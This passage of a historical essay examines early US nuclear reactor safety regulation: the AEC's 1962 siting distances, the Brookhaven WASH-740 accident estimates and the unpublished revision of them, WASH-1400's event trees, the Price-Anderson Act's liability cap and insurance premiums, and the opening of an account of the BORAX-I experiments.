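A person who spends two hours under the cloud, one kilometre from the reactor, receives a thyroid dose of about 0.35 rem per thermal megawatt of reactor power, or about 220 rem for Dresden's 630 megawatts. The dose falls with distance *d* as 1/*d*^1.5 and reaches 300 rem at about 810 metres, so Dresden's exclusion distance is half a mile. Over the whole passage of the cloud, the dose at one kilometre is about 12,000 rem. It falls to 300 rem at about 12 kilometres, or 7.4 miles, which is the outer edge of the low population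 zone. Multiplying that distance by 1⅓ gives 9.9 miles, the minimum distance to the nearest sizeable town.

With Swartout's limit of 150 rem, the exclusion distance would have been about 0.8 miles. Dresden had 0.5.

DiNunno and colleagues applied the method to fifteen reactors that companies and agencies had proposed or were authorized to build. The table lists seven, with the distance given by the old square-root rule added for comparison. All distances are in miles.

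| Plant | Thermal megawatts | Square-root rule | Exclusion distance: calculated | Exclusion distance: actual | Population centre: calculated | Population centre: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | 630 | 7.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.9 | 14.0 |
| Indian Point | 585 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| Yankee | 485 | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 21.0 |
| Detroit breeder | 300 | 5.5 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
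| Shippingport | 270 | 5.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Pathfinder | 203 | 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Elk River | 58 | 2.4 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 2.0 | 20.0 |

The calculated distances are close to the real ones for many plants, but this is weak evidence that the sites were safe, because the AEC meant the method to give results "generally consistent with current siting practices". It added the population centre distance partly because it fitted projects already under review. Still, five of the fifteen plants fell short on at least one distance. At Indian Point, the regulators considered the double containment adequate compensation for the shortfall.

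The new rule also let people live on almost all the land that the older rule would have put under the owner's control, provided there were few enough of them to protect in an emergency. For a reactor of 1,500 thermal megawatts, the older square-root rule gives controlled land out to 12.2 miles. The 1962 method gives an exclusion distance of 0.88 miles and a low population zone out to 13.3 miles.

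### The argument over fixed numbers

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards opposed the numerical site criteria for more than a year. Its letter to AEC chairman John McCone, *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), warned that nobody could prove the numbers by experiment and that they would give "a false sense of positiveness". The members called the reasoning behind the release of radioactive material they had assumed "admittedly loose". They also feared that official figures would discourage better ones, and that an owner who had met the criteria would stop watching for new problems at the site. They wanted the owner to analyse each site independently, and the committee to compare that analysis with its own generalized accident.

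Beck conceded that his figures were partly arbitrary, but he thought publishing them was better than having no published guidelines. He expected companies to do more research to "beat the system" by showing that their reactors were safer than the AEC assumed. The delay irritated McCone, who had promised the Joint Committee a rule.

In the compromise, the AEC changed the document from a rule to an interim guide and later moved the sample calculation out of it. The industry's trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, also wanted less emphasis on distance and more on safety equipment, and the AEC copied whole sections of the Forum's redraft word for word. The final guide encouraged applicants to argue for factors it left out. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference*, Consolidated Edison soon proposed a reactor at Ravenswood, inside New York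 City, but later withdrew the application.

Beck had the stronger practical argument, because towns like Jamestown needed to know the requirements before they spent money on a site. But the committee was right about the guide's false precision. Dresden's half-mile distance depended on a thyroid limit that nobody could justify, and the plant would have failed to meet the guide if that limit had been halved.

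### Accidents outside the calculation

DiNunno and colleagues believed that their method overstated the danger. They estimated that allowing for the fall in pressure inside the containment would cut the doses by a factor of 5 to 10, and that shifts in the wind over several days could cut them by a factor of 2 to 50. The cloud could also disperse 5 to 1,000 times better than they assumed in the weather that most sites have about three-quarters of the time. They also listed ways the danger could be greater. The core could in theory release six times as much radioactivity as they assumed, and up to 99 times as much of the long-lived fission products.

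The reviewers also knew they could never be sure they had considered every possible accident. Because they looked for the worst single failure, they gave less attention to sequences of small ones. According to Wellock, General Electric argued in the late 1960s that the AEC's list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones.

This gap mattered less for choosing sites than for designing plants and training operators. The siting calculation started from a melted core, regardless of how it had melted. At Three Mile Island, the containment worked even though the core had melted in a way that reviewers had not concentrated on. But engineers cannot design safeguards against a sequence of events they have not considered, or train operators to handle it.

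The calculation depended on the containment holding. At 0.1 per cent per day, a containment leaks about one part in 12,000 of its contents in the first two hours. If it failed completely at the start, people nearby could be exposed to thousands of times as much radioactive material as the exclusion distance allowed for. DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged that the consequences would be "many orders of magnitude" greater, and the AEC's Brookhaven study of 1957 had already estimated what such a release might do. The population centre distance gave large towns some protection in that case, but for Dresden it extended only about two and a half miles beyond the low population zone.

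In its letter to McCone, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards admitted that it had "tacitly assumed" the containment would hold. It did so because its members thought a broken pipe or vessel was unlikely to throw fragments through the containment wall. Steel that is warm enough tends to tear when it fails, rather than shatter as cold steel can. The members did not discuss whether a melted core could melt through the containment, which became the main worry about containment a few years later.

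## Estimates of a catastrophe in the Brookhaven study of 1957

Six years before the siting rule, Congress asked what an accident might cost if the containment failed, because power companies wanted protection against claims that no insurer would cover in full. Commissioner Libby gave the Joint Committee the AEC's answer in May 1956.

### Libby's figures and the correction

Libby described a "worst possible case" in which a core ruptured explosively after 100 days at full power and released all its fission products. For a reactor of 100 thermal megawatts, in a region with 200 to 500 people per square mile, he expected 20 to 50 deaths. Another 300 to 500 people might receive "possibly damaging levels of radiation", even with a fairly prompt evacuation. He put property damage at $50 million to $200 million. Mazuzan and Walker report that Frank Pittman, the deputy head of the licensing division,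 had made these estimates with help from the AEC's biology and medicine staff.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked whether, in that case, there was any point in talking about losses above $500 million. The question was awkward for Libby because the AEC was asking for unlimited government cover, arguing that nobody could know how large a loss might be. Libby called his totals "pretty conservative", then added that he was not sure they were upper limits.

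Companies were planning much larger reactors than the one Libby had described, including Dresden, which would be more than six times as powerful. On 13 June General Manager Fields sent the committee new figures in electric megawatts, using a rough ratio of four thermal megawatts to one electric.

| Estimate | Thermal megawatts | Property damage if all the fission products escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Libby, May 1956 | 10 | $5 million to $24 million |
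| Libby, May 1956 | 100 | $50 million to $200 million |
| Fields, June 1956 | 400 | $130 million to $600 million |
| Fields, June 1956 | 800 | $180 million to $900 million |

The totals rose because the reactors were larger. The highest estimate per thermal megawatt fell from $2 million for Libby's 100-megawatt reactor to about $1.1 million for Fields's largest. The committee kept the $500 million of government money in its bill, although a loss of $900 million was well above that amount even with private insurance added.

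### The reactor that Brookhaven studied

In July 1956 Anderson asked the AEC for a full study that explained its assumptions. Harold Price and Pittman planned one in three stages: how badly an accident would damage the reactor and how much radioactive material would escape, how much radiation people nearby would receive, and what the drifting cloud would contaminate farther away. They warned that on many points the available information would allow "little more than" intelligent guesses.

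The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which a group of universities ran for the AEC. Kenneth Downes, an engineer and physicist at the laboratory, directed the project. The commissioners received the study on 15 March 1957, ten days before the next hearings on the insurance bill. It was titled *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* and is usually called by its document number, WASH-740.

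Downes's team imagined a typical reactor that produced 500 megawatts of heat, or 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. It stood in a containment built to withstand pressure, beside a large body of water, about 30 miles from a major city and 2,000 feet from the site boundary. These choices were realistic for the time, since Indian Point was to be slightly larger and closer to New York City. The reactor had run for 180 days, long enough for most of its fission products to build up.

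The team then considered three releases. In the mildest, all the fission products left the core but stayed inside the containment. In the middle case, all the xenon, krypton, bromine and iodine escaped into the air, along with 1 per cent of the strontium. Iodine and strontium were the most dangerous to the body. In the worst case, half of all the fission products escaped.

For the two releases into the open air, the team considered dry and rainy weather, day and night, and two ranges of particle size. Rain deposits more of the material near the plant and leaves less to fall farther away. To estimate casualties and costs, the team also had to decide how much radiation injures a person and how much contamination makes property unusable.

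| What escaped from the containment | Deaths | Injuries | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None likely | None likely | The cost of evacuation and of land that people could not use |
| The volatile fission products and 1 per cent of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 | Up to $205,000 |
| Half of all the fission products | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 | $500,000 to $7 billion |

The $205,000 figure from Mazuzan and Walker looks too low because it accompanies an estimate of 13,000 injuries. Fields had also estimated $2 million to $8 million for a release of just 1 per cent of the fission products from a reactor slightly smaller than Brookhaven's. In the worst case, according to the antinuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007), radioactive material could contaminate up to 150,000 square miles, about the area of Montana.

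The team estimated that releasing half of the core's fission products into the air would cause between zero and 3,400 deaths and between $500,000 and $7 billion in damage. Most of that range came from different assumptions about the weather and the released particles. The team called the results "rough approximations" and said it had chosen pessimistic values where it was very uncertain. It declined to set an upper limit, because extreme weather combined with other unfavorable conditions could cause more damage.

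The $7 billion was nearly eight times Fields's highest figure from nine months earlier, although Brookhaven's reactor was smaller and lost only half its fission products. The same agency gave Congress both estimates. Even with a longer run before the accident (180 days against 100), Brookhaven's worst case put only a little over half as much long-lived material into the air (0.5 × 500 × 180, against 800 × 100). The higher figure must therefore come from the assumptions about how the cloud spread, how much contamination people could live with, and what it cost to move them or clean up.

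### Where the odds came from

The team called the probability of such an accident "exceedingly low" and added that nobody knew how low it was, and that probably nobody ever would. The team considered three ways to find out.

Reactors had run since 1942 with what the Brookhaven team called a "remarkable safety record", but for too few years to support a statistical estimate of the probability of a major accident. The team also saw that a good record could make people complacent, and that ageing reactors might develop faults their designers had not foreseen.

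Another method was to put a number on each factor that might cause or prevent an accident and combine the numbers, but the team had no reliable number for any of them. Most reactor designs tended to stabilize themselves, two strong barriers surrounded the core, and only some weather would carry a radioactive cloud towards many people. However, some designs ran at high pressure, years of radiation might weaken the materials, and hot uranium or zirconium might react with water violently enough to burst the containment.

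That left the opinions of experts. Some of those whom the team approached thought such a calculation impossible. Others would not give numbers because readers might take them for knowledge. The few who agreed gave these odds, per reactor per year:

- major damage to the core, with nothing escaping from the vessel: one in 100 to one in 10,000
- a significant release from the vessel that stays inside the containment: one in 1,000 to one in 10,000
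- a major release outside the containment: one in 100,000 to one in a billion

The team wrote that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". The numbers also came only from people willing to guess, who may have been more confident than those who refused.

The experts' estimates of how likely a release was differed by a factor of ten for a release inside the containment, but by a factor of 10,000 for a release outside it. If the same experts were the most pessimistic about both, they expected the containment to fail in about one in 100 such releases, while the most optimistic expected it to fail in one in 100,000. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how reliable the containment was.

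The estimated chance of a catastrophe ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion a year for each reactor, a range too wide to be useful for setting a price. The expected loss from a $7 billion accident would be $70,000 a year per reactor at the high end and $7 at the low end.

The team used these odds in one calculation, which it admitted was highly speculative. It assumed 100 reactors, the most pessimistic chance of a major release, and 3,000 deaths in each accident. That gives an average of three deaths a year (100 × 3,000 ÷ 100,000), or an annual risk of about one in 50 million for each American, compared with about one in 5,000 for dying in a car accident. This is a fair comparison of averages, but under these assumptions almost every year would pass without a death, and the rare year with an accident would have thousands.

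Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, accuses the team of confusing the small chance of a release from one reactor in one year with the much larger chance from a whole fleet over fifty years, which he says can be close to certainty. The car comparison covered 100 reactors, but only for a single year. At the most pessimistic odds, those reactors would have about a 5 per cent chance of a major release over fifty years, which is far from certainty but much less reassuring than one in 50 million.

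### What the study changed

American reactor safety work began before WASH-740, though people often treat the study as its starting point. Teller's committee had been reviewing reactors since 1947. The Joint Committee had put the $500 million into its bill in the spring of 1956, before Anderson asked for the study. Anderson's proposals to require public hearings and to put the Safeguards Committee into law grew out of the dispute over the Detroit breeder. He introduced them four days before the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, presented the study to the Joint Committee.

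The Brookhaven study did not change the vote on the indemnity bill. Downes's team had refused to name an upper limit on the damage, which supported the AEC's original case for unlimited cover, but the AEC had given up that demand to get a bill passed. Chet Holifield, the only member of the Joint Committee to oppose the final bill, cited the study's worst case to argue that the government might face claims of several billion dollars. The House passed the bill on a voice vote. The AEC later based the distances in its siting rule on something close to the study's mildest case.

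One can read the study as a candid disclosure. The AEC, which had orders to promote nuclear power, paid for an estimate of the worst that could happen, gave it to Congress before the vote and let its authors say how little they knew. Libby and Strauss wanted the AEC to stress that the accidents were hypothetical, which was true. The study gave Holifield the numbers he needed to argue against the bill.

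Many in the industry came to see the Brookhaven study as a frightening worst case with no usable estimate of its likelihood. Time magazine called it a problem of the AEC's own making and said it had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument, including Ralph Nader's. Wellock recounts that Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC in the 1970s, called it an "albatross around our necks".

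WASH-740 deserves credit for candour, since the AEC could not have published better estimates of the odds in 1957. But the complaint about its usefulness is also right, because a reviewer could not use it to judge whether a plant was safe enough or which of two designs was safer. Voters could read that an accident might kill 3,400 people, but they had only the experts' word that this would almost certainly not happen.

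### The revision that stayed unpublished

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked the AEC to update the study, a request Wellock calls a major mistake. Reactors were now larger and held more fission products, so Brookhaven's new estimates were worse. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives them as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. Estimated deaths had risen thirteenfold, while estimated injuries and damage had little more than doubled, perhaps because a larger release would turn many of the injuries into deaths.

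The AEC hoped that a better estimate of the odds of an accident would put these numbers in perspective, and hired Planning Research Corporation to calculate one. From the limited operating data, the firm could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in every 500 years of reactor operation. This upper limit was high because reactors had run for so short a time. But if accidents did happen at that rate, a country with 1,000 reactors could expect two major accidents a year.

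A second estimate combined judgement, failure data and diagrams of the safety systems. It put the odds of an accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per reactor-year. Wellock points out that even at the highest of these odds, a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had only one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the revision.

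The AEC never made the work formally secret, but it refused to give it to opponents of nuclear power who asked for it. It also refused Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, though it promised him an entirely new study. In both 1957 and 1965, the AEC had alarming estimates of the consequences of an accident and poor estimates of its probability, but it withheld the 1965 estimates. The case for calling the AEC candid is therefore much weaker for 1965 than for 1957.

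### Later studies with calculated odds

The study promised to Gravel became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it, and it took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, met Rasmussen in March 1972 to plan the work. Hanauer wanted to try to estimate probabilities, because a study of consequences alone "would be another WASH-740 with the risk still unquantified", but he accepted that the AEC might have to settle for such a study.

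Rasmussen's group estimated the probability of each failure, which Brookhaven had found impossible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the group's study, explains the method. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. These are the systems for shutdown, emergency cooling, removal of heat and radioactive material, and containment. A fault tree then uses the failure rates of each system's pumps, valves and power supplies to work out how likely that system is to fail.

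Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment fails early one time in 10. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of one in a million per reactor-year that all three happen, but this is correct only if the failures are independent or each later figure already allows for the earlier failures. If one electrical fault can disable both the cooling and the containment's equipment, the true chance is much higher. Rasmussen's group had to look for such shared causes separately.

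For 100 plants, the group put an individual's chance of being killed at one in 5 billion a year, a hundredth of Brookhaven's figure for the same number of reactors. This covered only deaths soon after an accident, not later cancers. The group also wrote that earlier studies had "deliberately maximized" the consequences. Yet its worst case, according to the Canadian campaign group CCNR, was 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 cases of radiation sickness, almost the same as Brookhaven's. The plants in the new study were about six times as powerful, so the estimated harm per megawatt had fallen, but the main change was a lower estimate of the odds of an accident.

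The group also trusted the containment less than most of Brookhaven's experts had. It expected that a melted core would eventually penetrate the concrete floor, but that the ground would then trap most of the radioactive material.

Critics attacked the study for its comparisons with other risks, missing data and calculation errors, and in 1979 the NRC withdrew part of its support. According to Wellock, the study later regained its standing because it had identified weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The Brookhaven study could not have identified a problem such as a stuck valve, because its three releases all began with the fission products already out of the core.

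A 1982 study by Sandia National Laboratories for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated the consequences of a worst-case meltdown at nuclear plants in the United States, using that year's population and prices, according to CCNR's *Figures From The CRAC-2 Report*. The NRC's assessment of five plants, first issued as a draft in 1987, gave the frequency of core damage as a range of probabilities because nobody could calculate a single certain value.

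## Insurers' judgement and the Price-Anderson Act

Insurance companies had to price the risk of reactor accidents in 1957. They knew no more about the odds than the experts Brookhaven had consulted, but unlike those experts, they would lose money if they guessed too low. The coverage they offered therefore shows how people with money at stake judged an unknown risk.

The problem first came up in Congress in 1954. While the government owned every reactor, it carried the risk itself. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic business, told the Joint Committee that a major accident could cost more than all the assets of any one contractor or insurer. He wanted private companies to buy as much insurance as they could and the government to cover the rest. Congress left this out of the 1954 Act, since the first private reactor was still years away. Under that Act, anyone who borrowed the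 government's fuel had to protect the government against claims for damage the fuel caused.

### What the insurers concluded in 1955

By March 1955 the AEC had given security clearances to ten executives of fire and casualty insurers, who read its records, visited its plants and questioned its officials. This Insurance Study Group reported in June that a catastrophe was a remote possibility but could be more serious than anything then known in industry.

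Insurers could treat damage to a reactor's machinery much as they treated damage to boilers. They knew less about the cost of cleaning radioactive material out of a plant, and they expected to sell very little cover for income lost while a plant stood idle. They worried most about liability to people outside the site. After a large accident, thousands of victims could file claims, and so could other insurers trying to recover what they had paid those victims.

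The executives called it "absolutely necessary" that the Safeguards Committee, or something like it, continue its work, and that applicants meet strict safety standards before they got a licence. The heads of two insurance pools later supported Senator Anderson's proposal to establish the committee in law. The insurers wanted more regulation when the AEC wanted as little as possible. But their support for the committee also means that they relied on the same reviewers who advised the AEC, so their willingness to insure a reactor was not independent evidence that it was safe.

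### Sixty million dollars a site

In October 1955 the insurers thought they could offer about $25 million of liability cover for each plant. Even several of the largest companies together could not provide the amount the atomic industry wanted, so the insurers formed pools, in which many companies each take a small share of every risk. Three pools existed by May 1956. Two, made up of shareholder-owned companies, expected to offer about $50 million a site between them. The third, made up of mutual companies, which are owned by their policyholders, hoped to add $11 million to $15 million.

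The insurers offered at least $60 million of coverage in total, when no other American industry had ever been offered more than $15 million. The offer partly reflected confidence in the nuclear industry, but its size depended on how much the member companies were prepared to lose in one event. They had not tried to match it to the damage a reactor could do. They told the AEC that they had done their part and that a catastrophe was beyond their obligations.

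Representative Chet Holifield drew the opposite conclusion from the same offer. In his dissent from the 1956 bill, he took the refusal of "hardheaded insurance companies" to cover reactors in full as a sign that the plants were too dangerous to build near cities. The offer doesn't firmly support either conclusion, because an insurer limits how much it could lose in any single event, however unlikely. The premiums are better evidence of how likely the insurers thought an accident was.

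### What the premiums implied

In February 1957 the pools quoted their first yearly premiums, which were $250,000 for the Dresden plant, $130,000 for Yankee, and between $55,000 and $64,000 for each of three research reactors. The first million dollars of cover cost the most, and its price depended on the reactor's type, use, size, location and containment. Each of the next four million cost half as much. Above $40 million, each million cost 2.5 per cent of the first, with a minimum of $1,000 a year for a power reactor.

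If Dresden's premium bought the full $60 million of coverage, it would pay for one total loss every 240 years. The price of the last million shows more directly how likely the insurers thought a catastrophe was, because only a very large accident would reach it. At $1,000 a year, the insurers would break even on that million if such an accident happened once in 1,000 years. Brookhaven's most pessimistic expert put the chance of a major release at one in 100,000 a year, so the insurers were charging at least a hundred times what that estimate would justify.

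A premium also has to cover expenses, profit and the chance that the insurer has misjudged the risk, so these rates do not mean that the insurers expected a disaster every thousand years. The pools called their rates provisional and promised to return much of the money after ten years if losses stayed small. Harold Price and Don Burrows of the AEC attributed the high rates to the lack of accident statistics.

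Experience since then supports their explanation only in part. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a site with one reactor in 2025 was about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, enough to fund one full payout every 455 years. Yankee's 1957 premium would have funded one every 460 years. The comparison is rough because today's reactors are several times larger, but the price per dollar of cover has hardly fallen in almost seventy years. That price probably never depended much on the estimated odds of a catastrophe. The premiums are therefore poor evidence of how safe the reactors were, though they are good evidence that insurers would not risk their own money on the experts' assurances alone.

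### Why the companies held back

Hudson Searing, the president of Consolidated Edison, said in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not stop his company from building Indian Point. By March 1956 he had changed his mind. He told a closed seminar of the Joint Committee that the company would build the reactor but would not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction.

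Utilities and reactor manufacturers worried about the size of a loss, even if the chance of one was small. After a $200 million accident, a utility with $60 million of insurance would have to pay the other $140 million itself. Manufacturers had the same problem, because victims could also sue the company that had designed the reactor or supplied a faulty part. Philip Sporn, who headed American Gas and Electric, said that only operating experience would show how large the risk was, but companies would not operate reactors until somebody covered it.

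At the 1955 hearings, Holifield complained that companies which had campaigned to be let into the business were now hesitating and asking for "a little incentive". The companies had a reason to exaggerate, since they were asking for public money. An advisory panel to the Joint Committee concluded in January 1956 that the lack of insurance would not delay any substantial private project for at least two or three years. When the first indemnity bill failed that summer, companies assured Lewis Strauss that their reactor programmes would continue.

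But they continued because they expected the bill to pass the following year. In March 1957 McCune told the Joint Committee that General Electric would stop work on Dresden if the bill failed again, and that all the company's civilian atomic contracts allowed it to do so. Nobody tested the threat. In early 1956 the AEC's staff had written that the case for government cover would depend on whether the industry would go ahead without it, not on new technical information about the hazard.

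### Unlimited cover or $500 million

William Mitchell, the AEC's general counsel, helped draft its proposal for unlimited cover. According to the minutes of an AEC meeting, he thought a catastrophe was so remote that nobody could calculate "the probability or extent of the risk". The staff argued that any ceiling would therefore be arbitrary and might leave victims without full compensation.

Senator Anderson, who had owned an insurance agency, thought Congress would never sign what he called "a blank check". His bill limited the government's share to $500 million per accident. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, had no hard evidence for the figure and chose the midpoint between zero and a billion dollars. *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* (Johnson, 1990) quotes his later explanation that he "cut it down the middle" between an industry that wanted unlimited cover and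 members of Congress who wanted none.

The AEC had the stronger argument, since the Brookhaven study soon produced a figure fourteen times as high as Anderson's. But the commissioners cared more about getting a law passed than about its exact terms, and in June 1956 they agreed not to question the main features of his bill. A dispute over whether the government should build its own reactors then delayed the bill, and Congress did not pass it until August 1957.

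The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed the AEC's draft for the president, also objected to the proposed charge. The AEC's staff had proposed to charge each reactor owner only $100 a year for administration, because they saw no way to price unlimited cover. The Bureau replied that the cover was worth money, so giving it away would be a subsidy. The final law included a fee.

### The terms of the 1957 Act

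The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 as *Public Law 85-256*, is named after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price. It required the owner of any plant of 100 electric megawatts or more to carry as much insurance as private companies would sell. The AEC could accept less coverage for smaller plants.

Above that amount, the government promised an indemnity of up to $500 million per accident for every plant licensed before August 1967. It protected the plant's owner and "any other person who may be liable", which included designers, builders and parts makers. Johnson explains that Congress mainly wanted to protect small suppliers with few assets. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader later objected that the indemnity also protected General Electric and Westinghouse.

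The Act also capped these companies' combined liability at $500 million plus the required insurance, or about $560 million for a large plant. If claims seemed likely to exceed the cap, a federal court could halt individual payments, divide the money among the victims and hold some back for injuries that might appear later. The cap did not cover damage to the reactor itself, which its owner still had to bear or insure.

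In return, the owner paid the government up to $30 a year for each thousand thermal kilowatts. For Dresden, at 630,000 kilowatts, that came to $18,900, or about $38 for each million dollars of cover, compared with the pools' minimum of $1,000. The AEC could reduce the fee for class 104 licences, which all the early power plants held.

### Paying for a $7 billion accident

Under unlimited indemnity, taxpayers would have paid whatever the insurers did not. The cap meant that victims would instead bear any loss above $560 million unless Congress voted them more money, which the Act did not require. The table applies the 1957 terms to four sizes of loss, including Brookhaven's worst case of $7 billion.

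| Total damage | Insurers pay | Government pays | Victims bear | Share of each claim paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing | Nothing | 100 per cent |
| $500 million | $60 million | $440 million | Nothing | 100 per cent |
| $900 million | $60 million | $500 million | $340 million | 62 per cent |
| $7 billion | $60 million | $500 million | $6.44 billion | 8 per cent |

A family that lost a $15,000 house in the $7 billion accident would receive $1,200, or 8 per cent of its loss. In practice it would get less, because the costs of investigating and defending claims came out of the same fund. If those costs used up $60 million, the payment would fall to about 7 per cent of the loss. The $7 billion also included only property damage, and the injured and the families of the dead would have claimed on the fund as well.

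*How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, a 1990 note in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, points out that when total liability is capped, what each victim receives depends on how many others are hurt. Someone injured by a plant near a city would receive less than someone with the same injury near a remote plant.

### Subsidy and weaker care

Holifield, who opposed the bill again in 1957, called it a substantial subsidy and said its supporters were hiding this by talking about protection for the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over the subsidy but does not estimate the subsidy's dollar value, which depends on the odds of an accident.

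At the pools' minimum rate, $500 million of extra cover for the Dresden plant would have cost $500,000 a year. The government charged at most $18,900, which makes the subsidy about $480,000 a year, nearly twice the plant's private premium. But on the most pessimistic odds from Brookhaven's experts, one in 100,000, the government would pay out no more than $5,000 a year on average, so the full fee would have more than covered the cost. The people living around the plant were also subsidizing it, because they would bear any loss above the cap. At the same odds and with $7 billion of damage, their subsidy was worth about $64,000 a year, and nobody paid them a premium for it.

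Critics also argue that a company will take less care to prevent damage if it does not have to pay for all of it. The Columbia note claims that the Act encouraged the industry to grow too fast and to build near large cities. But an owner still stood to lose the reactor, and paid a higher premium for a worse site or a weaker containment. The cap also reduced the incentive to take care by less than it seems to, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Once the damage exceeds its assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing more, even without a cap.

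Both points are weakest for the largest accidents. If a stronger containment reduced the damage from an accident from $7 billion to $2 billion, the owner would save little or nothing in liability. Licensing reviewers had to require this protection because neither premiums nor the threat of lawsuits gave owners enough reason to provide it.

The Act's defenders reply that it gave victims a fund they could count on, and that without it they would have had to sue a company that might go bankrupt. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supports this up to a point. According to the NRC, insurers were ready to pay by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to the families and later repaid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million.

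The later settlement of the residents' lawsuit went less smoothly. Johnson notes that two years after it, people with losses had received only about $2.3 million, while the lawyers who arranged it had received more than $2.5 million. The accident was far too small to test the cap. Holifield came to support the Act in the 1960s because, according to Johnson, he decided the industry had behaved responsibly since 1957 and had not gained an unfair advantage.

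### The 1966 waivers and the Duke Power case

The 1957 Act created a fund, but victims still had to win their cases under state law. A company could argue that the victim had been careless too, or had sued too late. David Cavers, a law professor at Harvard, proposed in 1964 that Congress take such defences away, and Congress did so in 1966. Since then, plant owners have had to waive them after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", an accident that the regulator finds has caused substantial radiation levels and damage off the site.

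Victims of such an accident no longer have to prove that anyone was negligent, but they must still prove that radiation made them ill. This is very hard with cancer, which has many causes and can take decades to appear. Claimants originally had to sue within ten years of the accident. The 1975 amendments extended this to twenty, but the Columbia note cites medical experts who believed that about five-sixths of cancers caused by radiation appear after more than twenty years.

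The Carolina Environmental Study Group challenged the cap in a case involving Duke Power's plants, and in 1977 a federal district court ruled it unconstitutional. The court found that the amount had no rational relation to the possible losses, that the limit encouraged irresponsible behaviour by plant owners, and that victims had lost their rights under state law without getting anything in return. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. The ruling allowed Congress to set a cap, but it did not show that $560 million was a good estimate of the damage.

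### From government money to shared premiums

Congress renewed the Act in 1965 and again in 1975, when it began to move the cost from taxpayers to the industry. Cannon (1975) explained the new arrangement to President Ford in *H.R. 8631*, a White House memorandum with papers from several agencies. Private insurers by then offered $125 million, leaving the government to cover $435 million. Under the amendments, every reactor owner would pay up to $5 million after a large accident at any plant. These deferred premiums would completely replace the government's share once 87 reactors were paying, which happened in 1982. Congress also stopped legal costs from reducing the money available to victims.

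In 1988 it raised the cap to about $7 billion. This was the figure in Brookhaven's worst case, but after 31 years of inflation the money was worth much less. The latest extension, passed in 2024, lets the NRC bring new reactors into the system until the end of 2065. The Congressional Research Service gives the terms as of February 2025:

| Layer | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site where the accident happens | $500 million |
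| Deferred premiums from 95 reactors, at about $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Possible surcharge of 5 per cent on those premiums | About $0.8 billion |
| Total for one accident | About $16.3 billion |

No accident has cost more than the first layer. If one did, victims might wait years for the full amount, because each reactor's owner pays at most $24.7 million a year, which comes to about $2.3 billion a year for the whole industry. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything above the total, and the law does not specify where the money would come from.

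The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan suggests that the total could still be too low. Three reactors released radioactive material, and media reports put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. The US limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

Reactors below 100 electric megawatts are exempt from the deferred premiums and remain under rules close to the 1957 system. A plant with six reactors of 77 megawatts each would need a single insurance policy of no more than $74 million. The government would cover the rest up to a total of $560 million, a limit that has not changed since Ramey chose his midpoint.

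## Experiments that drove reactors to failure on purpose

Before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, scientists in the Idaho desert had deliberately blown up a reactor to study what would happen. The AEC had opened its National Reactor Testing Station there in 1949, after Teller's committee asked for a remote place to run dangerous experiments. Tests at the station soon replaced guesses about runaway chain reactions with measurements. It took far longer to get measurements for loss of coolant, the accident that AEC reviewers used to judge sites.

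### BORAX-I

In the early 1950s, reactor designers kept cooling water under pressure so that it would not boil in the core. They expected steam bubbles to make the chain reaction erratic and perhaps overheat the fuel. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024), Samuel Untermyer of the Argonne laboratory expected the opposite because of what he had observed when a control rod accidentally came out of a very low-power reactor in Chicago. Steam pushes out the water that slows the neutrons, so he thought boiling would weaken the chain reaction until it stopped.

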